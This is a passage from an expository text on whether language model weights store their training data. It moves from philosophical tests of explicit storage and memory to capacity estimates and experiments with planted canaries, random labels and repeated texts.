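The four-unit memory described earlier held neither of its patterns explicitly by Steiner's definition, yet it recalled both, and someone could erase either one without erasing the other. Failing Steiner's test is therefore not evidence that an item is hard to recover or remove.

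### An encrypted file, a set of axioms and a recited poem

Many encryption schemes scramble a document block by block, so each page still occupies a definite stretch of the file. The encrypted document is nearly as explicit as the original when judged by its structure. When explicitness is judged by how much computation it takes to read the document, the answer depends on the user. Someone with the key can read the file in moments, while someone without it may face 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible keys for the same file. A claim that information is explicit in Kirsh's sense is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the user and what that user already has.

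A set of axioms contains its theorems only in Dennett's implicit sense. None of the axioms states that there are infinitely many primes, for example, so on the structural view that theorem isn't explicitly stored. The structural view doesn't distinguish further among theorems, but a test based on how much work it takes to derive them does. From the usual axioms of arithmetic, 2 + 2 = 4 takes a few steps to prove, while other theorems have taken mathematicians centuries, and no general procedure can decide for every arithmetical sentence whether the axioms imply it.

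Information can also be derivable without ever having been recorded. If "contains" covered everything derivable, a set of axioms would contain theorems that nobody has written down yet. Similarly, a model that has learned to multiply can give a product that appears nowhere in its training data. So when a model produces something it could have worked out, the output alone doesn't show that the item was in the training data.

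Suppose a network recites a poem only when someone gives it the first line. We may not know of any part of the weights that belongs to the poem alone, in which case we have no reason to call the poem explicit on the structural view. The poem does well if we judge by how much computation it takes to retrieve, at least when starting from the first line. Each new token takes one run through the network, and that run takes no longer if the network has also memorized a thousand other poems.

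A network that can recite a poem may still do badly on Clark's scale of variety, since it may be unable to say which line comes before a given one. People have the same difficulty with the alphabet, and have to recite it from the beginning to find the letter before Q. Once the network has recited the poem, though, the text is in its context and it can answer many more questions about the poem. It previously lacked a way to get from the question to the poem. Failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that the text is missing from the weights.

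### Tests of tacit knowledge in language models

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 test for tacit knowledge to language models. Budding's example is a network that correctly says whether a tourist attraction is in Paris or Berlin. Correct answers alone don't reveal what produces them. For Davies, the network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only if one internal mechanism handles all the inputs about the tower, however a user phrases them. An experimenter can check by altering the mechanism. If it is shared, all the answers about the tower change together. If the network has memorized each question with its answer separately, altering one pair changes only that answer.

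Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail his test. Their activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no exact feature that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that language models give similar representations to inputs with similar meanings, and that similarity is enough. She cites experiments in which changing one stored fact also changed the answers to paraphrases, and calls this evidence preliminary.

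Memorized pairs fail Davies's test, even though each could be stored locally, in its own part of the network, and be removable on its own. A test for knowledge can therefore give the opposite result from a test for stored text, so an auditor looking for a document can't substitute one for the other.

A search for a particular item in a model may also fail because the model represents it only tacitly, in Dennett's sense. Many interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, look for features, which are directions in a model's activation space that each stand for one concept. Lewis Smith, who worked on this at Google DeepMind, argued in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that a complete list of features might still leave out things the model tacitly represents. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search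 200 moves deep, and its reasons may not be explicitly stored anywhere in the system. In a later review, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) also doubt that researchers can safely match internal features to beliefs, and they want interpretability to start from behaviour. If either argument is right, finding a feature for an item is some evidence that the model represents it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

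### Why remembering needs the right kind of cause

None of these tests depends on where the information came from. But philosophers of memory have made origin central since 1966, when C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published their causal theory of remembering. According to Michaelian and Robins's *Beyond the causal theory?*, the theory holds that a person remembers an event only if she experienced it, represents it now, and does so because of that experience.

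Their example is Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. He starts to invent stories about his past, and one happens to match the show in every detail. Roger isn't remembering the show, but someone who did remember it could tell the same story word for word. If the magician had used a dove instead of a rabbit, however, that person would have mentioned a dove, and Roger would still have told the story with the rabbit. A causal condition separates memory from a lucky match because it concerns whether the story depends on the event, which comparing the two can't show.

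A causal link isn't enough. Suppose that Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and that Lane describes it back to him afterwards. Roger's new account does depend on what he saw, but he has relearned it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the link to run through a memory trace, a state inside the person that the experience left behind. They allowed extensive prompting, as long as the trace still contributes to the account. Their test depends on the role of the outside information rather than its quantity.

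Martin and Deutscher used a further case to work out what a trace must be like. Roger is hypnotized at the show, which leaves him disposed to accept whatever he hears in a certain state, and Lane later tells him about the show while he is in that state. The experience left something inside Roger that helps to produce his account, but the content comes from Lane. Martin and Deutscher concluded that the trace itself must supply the content. They called it a structural analogue of the experience and compared it to the groove of a record. Deutscher (2017) writes in *Memory* that people remember an event only to the extent that they retain an analogue of some aspect of it, and otherwise imagine or infer.

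Each of Roger's cases has a counterpart in a language model. A model may produce a sentence from an unpublished diary by chance. It may find a poem through a web search, which resembles relearning from Lane. Or a user may paste the poem into the prompt and ask for it back, in which case the model uses an ability learned in training to repeat words the user supplied. When a model is given the first line of a poem and produces the rest, that line may be only a prompt in Martin and Deutscher's sense, if the rest comes from the weights.

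Later philosophers doubted that human memory has traces of the kind the causal theory needs. John Sutton argued that memories are "blended, not laid down independently once and for all", and that people reconstruct them at recall. On this view, many experiences shape the same connections, and a single recollection may draw on many of them. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports that critics emphasize this point because it seems to break the link between a memory and one particular event.

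Kourken Michaelian at first kept a weaker form of the causal condition, which required some content to come from the event but let the person add more at recall. He later dropped the condition because psychological research suggested to him that the same process may be at work whether or not any content comes from the event, so the causal link doesn't mark a difference in kind. Markus Werning takes a position between these two, proposing minimal traces that causally link a recollection to an experience but carry no content of their own.

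Even if Michaelian is right about people, the causal question about weights still applies. Whether a model depends on a document is a question about the model's history, whatever process produces the output. That question can sometimes be answered despite blending, as the four-unit memory showed.

Blending does show that a question about causes must specify exactly what it is about. The causal condition may hold for a poem's wording but not for any individual copy of it, as with the thousand pages about Canberra.

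### The decoder that can find anything

Zenon Pylyshyn defined a rule as explicitly encoded if and only if "there exists some mapping" between the rule as written and the physical states of the system. Steiner objects that Pylyshyn doesn't say what kind of mapping counts. Without some restriction, the definition excludes almost nothing, because anyone can construct a mapping from the states of a sufficiently complicated object to any text. In Tyler Cowen's example, a suitable mapping converts the length of a toothpick into today's newspaper. Testing how much effort it takes to read the text doesn't solve the problem by itself, since reading may be quick for someone who already has the mapping. The causal condition does exclude the toothpick, because the newspaper had no effect on its length, but it can't settle cases where the object's history is in dispute.

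Cooper and Grimmelmann reply to Cowen that the information is in the instructions for looking. Counting the information in the decoder makes this reply precise. A one-time pad encrypts a message by comparing each bit with one bit of a random key and writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The message 1011 with the key 0110 gives 1101. Decrypting 1101 with the key 1010 instead gives 0111, and with the key 1101 it gives 0000. Each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages has a key that produces it, so the encrypted text alone gives no evidence about which message was sent. Someone who picks a key to produce a chosen message has put all of that message's information into the key.

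A fixed, published method can decrypt a million-bit file with a 256-bit key. There are only 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the file can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. Choosing the key can therefore account for at most 256 bits of the result, and if a long readable document appears, nearly all of its information came from the file.

Searching for a text has a similar drawback. Someone looking for a particular ten-digit number in a stream of random digits must check about ten billion positions on average. Recording the number's position then takes about ten digits, as many as the number itself.

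A test for whether an object contains an item should subtract only the decoder's information about that item. A decoder can be large without holding any such information. The software that displays a PDF is bigger than most documents, and a reader of French poetry knows far more French than any one poem contains. Subtracting all of that would lead to the absurd result that a short PDF contains nothing. One safeguard is to fix the decoder before anyone chooses the item, so that nobody can build the item into it. Another is to keep the decoder and change the object. PDF software shows a different document when it opens a different file, so the document comes from the file. If an expert who reconstructs a deleted text from a hard drive would write the same text when given a blank drive, the text came from the expert.

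With a language model, the decoder is the software that runs it plus the prompt. The software is the same for every text, so it can't be the source of a particular poem. The prompt may have been chosen to suit the poem, so all the information in it counts as part of the decoder's contribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a first line of ten tokens can carry at most about 166 bits, whereas listing the token numbers for the next 200 tokens would take about 3,300 bits.

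Part of that difference comes from how predictable the poem is in general, and researchers can measure that part by giving the same first line to a comparable network trained without the poem.

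## How many bits of training data the weights can hold

We can measure how much a network holds about a particular text by comparing it with a network trained without that text. Under each network, the text has a code length of about −log₂ p bits, as given earlier, where p is the probability that network assigns to the text. If the code length is greater under the second network, the difference measures what the first network's weights hold about that text in particular. Researchers have added up these differences over entire training sets to estimate how much a network can hold in total.

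### From probabilities to bits

Arithmetic coding is a standard way to compress text using a model's probabilities. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is p, the probability of the whole text, and the encoder writes a binary fraction that lies inside it. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final interval is 1/16 wide, and identifying it takes about four bits, since −log₂(1/16) = 4. A decoder with the same model recovers the tokens by dividing the interval in the same way.

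Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compared this method with ordinary compression programs on the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. Gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size, and LZMA2, the method used by 7-Zip, reduced it to 23.0%. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3%. But decompressing the file also requires Chinchilla, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the weights included, the compressed file is 140 times as large as the original text.

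Although trained mainly on text, Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their original size, better than the image format PNG. Compression can therefore come from general predictability alone.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by subtracting what a reference model can already predict. The reference model stands for the general patterns in the data, and the formula is:

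memorization of x = log₂ p(x | trained model) − log₂ p(x | reference model)

They count a negative result as zero. They call this quantity "unintended memorization" and use "generalization" for the rest of the information the model holds about the text. An answer the model could compute itself, such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰, should count as generalization.

A 50-token passage might take 150 bits to encode with the reference model. If the trained model gives each token a probability of 0.99, it encodes the passage in only 0.7 bits, so its weights hold about 149 bits specific to that passage. If it encodes the passage in 110 bits, its weights hold 40 bits about the passage, but random sampling would produce the passage only once in 2¹¹⁰ tries. This measure detects partial retention that extraction attempts would miss. The passage can be recovered only if the trained model encodes it in few bits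 or the prompt supplies the missing information.

The result depends on the choice of reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a model trained on a larger collection that included the smaller model's training texts. If the reference model had also memorized some of those texts, the formula would count the smaller model's memorization of them as generalization and give too low a figure for memorization.

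### Filling small models with random strings

Random strings avoid this problem because they have no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carried 704 bits. A model can predict such a sequence better than chance only by storing information about it. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size.

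The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger ones, the total number of bits memorized rose to a ceiling and stayed there. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across sixteen model shapes, the ceiling ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, and the overall estimate was about 3.6. These models stored each weight in 16 bits. Using 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used very few of the extra bits to memorize data.

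Once the training data exceed a model's capacity, the total information it retains stays about the same, so it retains less of each item on average. A fully trained model given ten times as much random data as it can hold retains about a tenth of the information in each sequence. Models trained on the largest datasets retained less than their capacity, probably because training ended too soon.

Real text has patterns that help predict many texts at once, so a model can learn these instead of memorizing. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web pages. As the dataset grew, memorization rose until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as the model learned more general patterns. The model's predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity, a pattern known as double descent.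 One explanation they offer is that a model that can't store each text separately has to share information between texts.

But the loss of detail was uneven. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could hold, the most memorized texts tended to be those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained passages in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token. Repetition can't explain this, because the dataset contained no duplicates. So a model can store a few texts completely even when the average text gets only a small share of its capacity.

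### Why the estimate for facts is lower

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge models store and found about 2 bits per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

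Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and the values of the attributes. A phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" added nothing to the total, even if the model could reproduce it exactly. In most of their tests the wording varied each time a fact appeared, and after some further training the models could answer questions such as when a given person was born. Their figure therefore measures facts that a model can use, while Morris and colleagues' figure measures exact strings, in models that had nothing else to learn. The two estimates don't conflict, because a model that holds 2 bits of facts per parameter may also hold grammar and some exact wording, which Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count.

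Junk in the training data can also reduce how much useful information a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. When a special token was placed before the useful text, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, they stored half as much as without the junk.

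Later studies support the figure for facts but show that the result depends on the set-up. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models to recall random facts perfectly, tuning the training more thoroughly than earlier researchers had and showing each fact up to 40,000 times. On the larger datasets, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, and this number appeared to be levelling off. The paper's main finding is that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width. However, width is a poor measure of these models' size, because they had a separate row of weights for every person or thing mentioned, and in the largest test those rows made up 99% of all parameters.

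Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied Morris and colleagues' method to another family of small models, trained to learn random answers to given inputs. They found a capacity of about 0.79 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 therefore applies to one kind of model under one kind of training, and other conditions can give quite different numbers.

### What 70 billion parameters could hold

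At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion parameters hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes). Meta's Llama 3 70B has that many parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so the training data is about 60 terabytes (TB, thousands of gigabytes).

A 100,000-word novel takes up about 600 kilobytes (KB, thousands of bytes), at six bytes per word including the space. Chinchilla's 8.3%, the best compression available, is a fair assumption for testing whether the whole corpus could fit. LZMA2's 23% is a safer assumption for the novel, because the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive markup and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

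| | Size |
|---|---|
| Training corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB |
| The same corpus compressed to 8.3% | 5 TB |
| File of 70 billion 16-bit weights | 140 GB |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 31.5 GB |
| Capacity at 0.79 bits per parameter | 6.9 GB |
| Novel of 100,000 words | 600 KB |
| The same novel compressed to 23% | 138 KB |

Even the compressed corpus is about 160 times as large as the estimated capacity, which is one bit for every 60 tokens of training data. The compressed novel would use about 0.0004% of the capacity, so about 228,000 such novels would fill it. A real model could not devote all its capacity to novels, because its weights also have to hold grammar, facts and everything else it has learned.

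These figures extrapolate a long way, since Llama 3 70B is 3,500 times as large as the largest models whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test how well one can tell training texts from other texts. The training of the measured models was also unusually repetitive. The 6.86-million-parameter model would have been trained about 57,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill it, whereas a commercial model may be trained on a web page only once or a few times. Morris and colleagues write that their results may not carry over to other set-ups, and Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 bits as a general fact about large language models.

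The amount a model can recall still seems to depend on its size at the scale of commercial models, though the evidence doesn't give a figure in bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions that included very obscure facts. The share of correct answers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted recall better than the number in use.

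The two main conclusions hold even if the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight is badly wrong. A file of 16-bit weights can't hold more than 16 bits per weight, however the model was trained. At that limit, 70 billion weights would hold less than 3% of the compressed corpus. At Song and Ye's much lower figure, the model would still have room for about 50,000 novels.

Lemley and Cooper quote an estimate by Milad Nasr and colleagues that models use about 10% of their capacity for exact text, but caution that such averages depend on the model, the data and the extraction method. A tenth of 31.5 GB could hold about 23,000 novels, though the memorized text could equally be millions of short fragments.

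### The "compressed copy" and "too small" arguments

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, argue that the weights are a compressed version of the training data. In their account, training compresses the data, running the model decompresses it, and the prompt acts as a decoding key. They compare Llama 3 70B's 15 trillion training tokens, at 17 bits each, with its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, which gives a ratio of about 230 to 1. (Both of their printed totals are a million times too large, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) They accept that the model preserves some items much better than others, but argue that one can still decompress single works from it, "at least in principle", and that the weights may therefore be a copy or an adaptation of any of them.

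For most works this can't be right. Chinchilla's 8.3% is a ratio of 12 to 1, so a file 230 times smaller than its training data must have lost most of the information in it. Also, when Chinchilla compresses a page to 8.3% of its size, the result is a file separate from the weights, and nobody can be sure of getting the page back from the weights without it. The weights supply only what makes the page predictable, which may be no more than what it shares with other pages. They supply nearly the whole text only when the separate file shrinks to almost nothing, as it does for a passage that takes only 0.7 bits to encode. The weights can accurately be called a compressed copy of passages like that, but for most of the corpus one can say at most that the text influenced the weights.

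The same ratio rules out a model storing its whole corpus, but not its storing particular works. The figure of one or two bytes per image for Stability AI's image generator seems to support the opposite argument, that a file so much smaller than its training data can't contain copies of it. But this argument assumes that every item gets the average share.

Training does not tend to divide capacity equally. Memorizing a passage that occurs a thousand times in the corpus improves the model's predictions in a thousand places, but the weights need to store it only once. A page that occurs once may take up as much room and improves predictions in only one place. The unusual texts that Morris and colleagues' model memorized show that shares can be very unequal even without repetition. The argument also weakens as models grow because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note, a larger model has more space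 for high-fidelity compressions of its training data.

However, room for a work in a model's weights is not evidence that the weights contain it. *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content*, a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argues that Morris and colleagues' result can't prove that a model has memorized any particular plaintiff's work. It cites a negligence case in which the plaintiff tried to use statistical probability to show that the defendant had sold a certain tyre, and the court held that this "would at best be a guess". Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data and would have fitted into Llama 3.1 70B as easily as the first Harry Potter book. When Lemley and Cooper prompted the model with the novel's opening sentences, the model named some of the characters but wrote a different story.

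## Experiments that plant known items in the training data

Capacity can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the first Harry Potter book but not *Sandman Slim*. The training data may have held more copies of Harry Potter or more quotations from it, or the book's sentences may be easier to predict. These causes tend to occur together in real data, and there is no Llama 3.1 trained without the book to compare against.

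An experimenter who controls the training data can separate the causes by testing directly whether the model depends on an item. She can randomly choose which items to include and how often, train the model, and compare the included items with similar ones she left out. Or she can train the same network several times with an item and several times without it. If the two sets of models differ by more than chance would explain, the item caused the difference.

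### Networks fitted to random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.65 million weights learned all the assigned labels. It labelled new photographs correctly 9.78% of the time, no better than guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. Networks also learned random labels for images of pure noise.

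As with Morris and colleagues' random strings, the network could fit the labels only by encoding them individually. Each label carries about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so together they come to 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight, which is well within the capacity estimates given earlier. But the network encoded only the labels. It returns a label when given a photograph, and the experiment gives no reason to think that anyone could recover the photograph from the weights.

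The experiment refuted many theorists' assumption that networks do well on new data because something stops them from fitting arbitrary data. It doesn't show that a network trained on true labels memorizes them too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from it only that a learning method can do well on new data without being restricted to simple models. A network can also learn something general while memorizing. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still pick up properties of the images, which sometimes helps when researchers train them further on new images.

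More recent experiments mix a little nonsense into ordinary data. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 noise images with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it fitted everything. They then kept only the components of the first layer's weights that most affect the network's outputs across the whole dataset. The network still classified real photographs almost as accurately as before, but it got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. Doing the same to the last layer reduced accuracy on both equally. The memorized labels, as a group, could therefore be partly separated from the network's general skill, but the method can't remove one chosen item.

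### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to know whether a system that completes people's sentences might reveal private data from its training set. They planted sentences containing randomly chosen secrets, which they called canaries, and scored the trained model by a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

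To find the rank, they listed every secret they could have planted and sorted the list by the probability the model gave each one.

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9. After training on five megabytes of financial news plus this sentence, the model ranked the planted number first, so its exposure was 29.9 − 0 = 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000, the exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Without training on the sentence, any rank would have been equally likely, so the exposure would have been below 1 about half the time.

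The numbers that were not planted serve as the comparison, in place of a second model. Because the researchers chose 281265017 at random, only training could make the model systematically favour it, and the chance of it ranking first by luck was one in a billion.

High exposure doesn't mean that the model will output the secret. The planted number was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable number, 281265117, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would never have produced the planted number. Exposure can also stay low despite heavy repetition. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the data for Smart Compose, Google's email-completion system, which trained on billions of word sequences. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of candidates, and their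 extraction methods could not have recovered it.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that the score depends heavily on how one plants the secret. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to classify messages from bank customers. Each canary was a message with a customer's name and a four-digit code, and the model had to include the code in its answer. When the researchers blanked out the code in the message, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 within 16 appearances. When they left the code visible, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. A model that can copy the code already gives it a probability near 1, so the loss is near zero and training does almost nothing to store the code in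 the weights.

A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Median exposure for codes that appeared four times was 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the data mixed canaries with different numbers of repetitions. A low score for a canary is therefore weak evidence that a real customer's record is safe.

### Training with and without one example

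Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured dependence for the ordinary examples in a dataset. Their score for example i, which has label yᵢ, is:

mem(i) = P(a model trained on all the data gives yᵢ) − P(a model trained on all the data except i gives yᵢ)

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. If models label a photograph correctly 98% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.78. An easy photograph that both sets of models label correctly scores zero, however well the network fits it.

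Computing this directly for 50,000 examples, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, giving each model a random 70% of the data. About 1,400 models had trained on any given photograph and 600 had not, so the same 2,000 runs gave a score for every photograph.

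About 32% of the ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training photograph substantially raised accuracy on one test photograph, usually a visibly similar one.

The score misses information that occurs more than once. Suppose a network can memorize a picture's label from one copy. If the dataset holds two copies, 70% of the models trained without one copy were still trained on the other, so each copy scores only 0.3. With a thousand copies, each scores almost zero, as each of the thousand pages about Canberra would.

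Researchers now apply the same idea to text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes "counterfactual memorization" as the average accuracy on a text for models trained on it, minus the average accuracy for models that were not. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models can give an unbiased estimate of this difference if the one that trains on the text is chosen at random, but that the estimate is noisy because any two training runs also differ in other ways.

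These averages describe a training procedure rather than a particular file of weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that asking what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained is different from asking how an example affected one specific model, and that researchers often confuse the two. A document may have little effect on average but a large effect in the run that produced the released model, for instance because it happened to come last.

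### Feldman's argument that accuracy can require memorization

Successful training methods readily fit random labels, even though a random label is useless for predicting anything else. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that training methods would lose accuracy on real data if they did not memorize isolated examples.

He treats each class as a mixture of many kinds. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and background. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. If such an example belongs to a kind that makes up about 1/n of all cases, the model will encounter more of that kind and should memorize the label. But the example may instead be an outlier that will hardly ever recur. A learner can't distinguish the two from one example, so it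 has to memorize both to benefit from the useful ones.

The cost of not doing so depends on τ₁, the expected frequency of a kind given that it appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a kind, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

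He works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the labels of the one-offs gets nine-tenths of them wrong, so the added error is about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error here is about 15%.

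The proof needs several assumptions. The model must be unable to predict the label of a rare example from the rest of the data. What it learns from that example must carry over to others of the same kind, which Feldman calls coupling. When some labels are wrong, the observed label must still be the most likely one by some margin, and ignoring it adds less error when that margin is smaller. There must also be enough kinds with a frequency near 1/n, or τ₁ is negligible. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far these theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's pairs support the argument for ImageNet, but the 1,462 test photographs in them were only 2.92% of the test set.

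Feldman's argument is also about labels. A model could remember that a strange photograph shows a heron and keep nothing else about the photograph. So the argument gives a good reason to expect that accurate models will depend on single examples, but not to expect that anyone can recover those examples. His theorem doesn't prove that a language model has to store sentences word for word.

### Repetition, model size and the length of the prompt

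Most of these experiments used small networks or fine-tuning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of public data. They trained a standard version of each model and a version with book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts added to the data. They randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts, so that the counts would be right.

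More copies led to more memorization, and the larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. But the same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one. Memorization therefore depends on how large a share of the training data the copies make up, which may also explain the low exposure in Smart Compose.

The number of copies needed for memorization depended on how memorization was measured. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model assigned to it, but the model didn't reproduce more of the passage exactly until there were 16 copies. At four copies, the passages therefore met the test for dependence but not yet the one for recoverability.

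Recall also depended heavily on the prompt. After training on 16 copies of an invented biography, the same model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included all the text before that detail, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments at once by retraining a small version of OLMo 2 with 1.8% of its data altered. Planting test questions four times raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and planting them 144 times raised it by 19. The ten experiments hardly affected one another, and Wei and colleagues also found little interference between their groups of planted texts. This seems to conflict with the strong interactions that Schwarzschild and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the OpenAI canaries shared a format and made up a much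 larger part of a small training set, so learning some of them helped the model learn the rest.

### When the model sees an item

Models can forget text they were trained on. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-weight models on data in which the planted texts appeared during only one quarter of training. Models that saw the texts in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while models that saw them in the last quarter memorized more than if the copies had been spread evenly. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly found that the probability of a batch of text jumped just after the model trained on it, and that much of the gain then faded.

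Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in training. Whether this helps depends on the size of each training step, which many developers reduce as training proceeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each canary eight times at different stages of fine-tuning and obtained these median exposures, out of a maximum of 13.29:

| | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
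|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Shrinking step size | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a shrinking step size, the order reverses, because the last canaries barely change the weights.

By contrast, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorization in the Pythia models, whose training data is public, happens early. The findings are compatible if the texts Pythia memorizes early keep recurring, since natural duplicates are scattered throughout training.

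### Near-duplicates

A text can also recur in slightly different forms, such as edited news reports or different editions of a poem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages along with altered versions and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. In the four models they tested, a version with 10 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and a version with half the tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19. The effect depended much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning.

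In an earlier experiment, described in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted passages in a model's training data and used a statistical test designed to score them above similar passages the model never saw. When a passage had appeared once, the test ranked it above an unseen passage 59% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 68% when the training data also included nine versions of the passage, each with 32 tokens replaced, and was 90% with ten exact copies.

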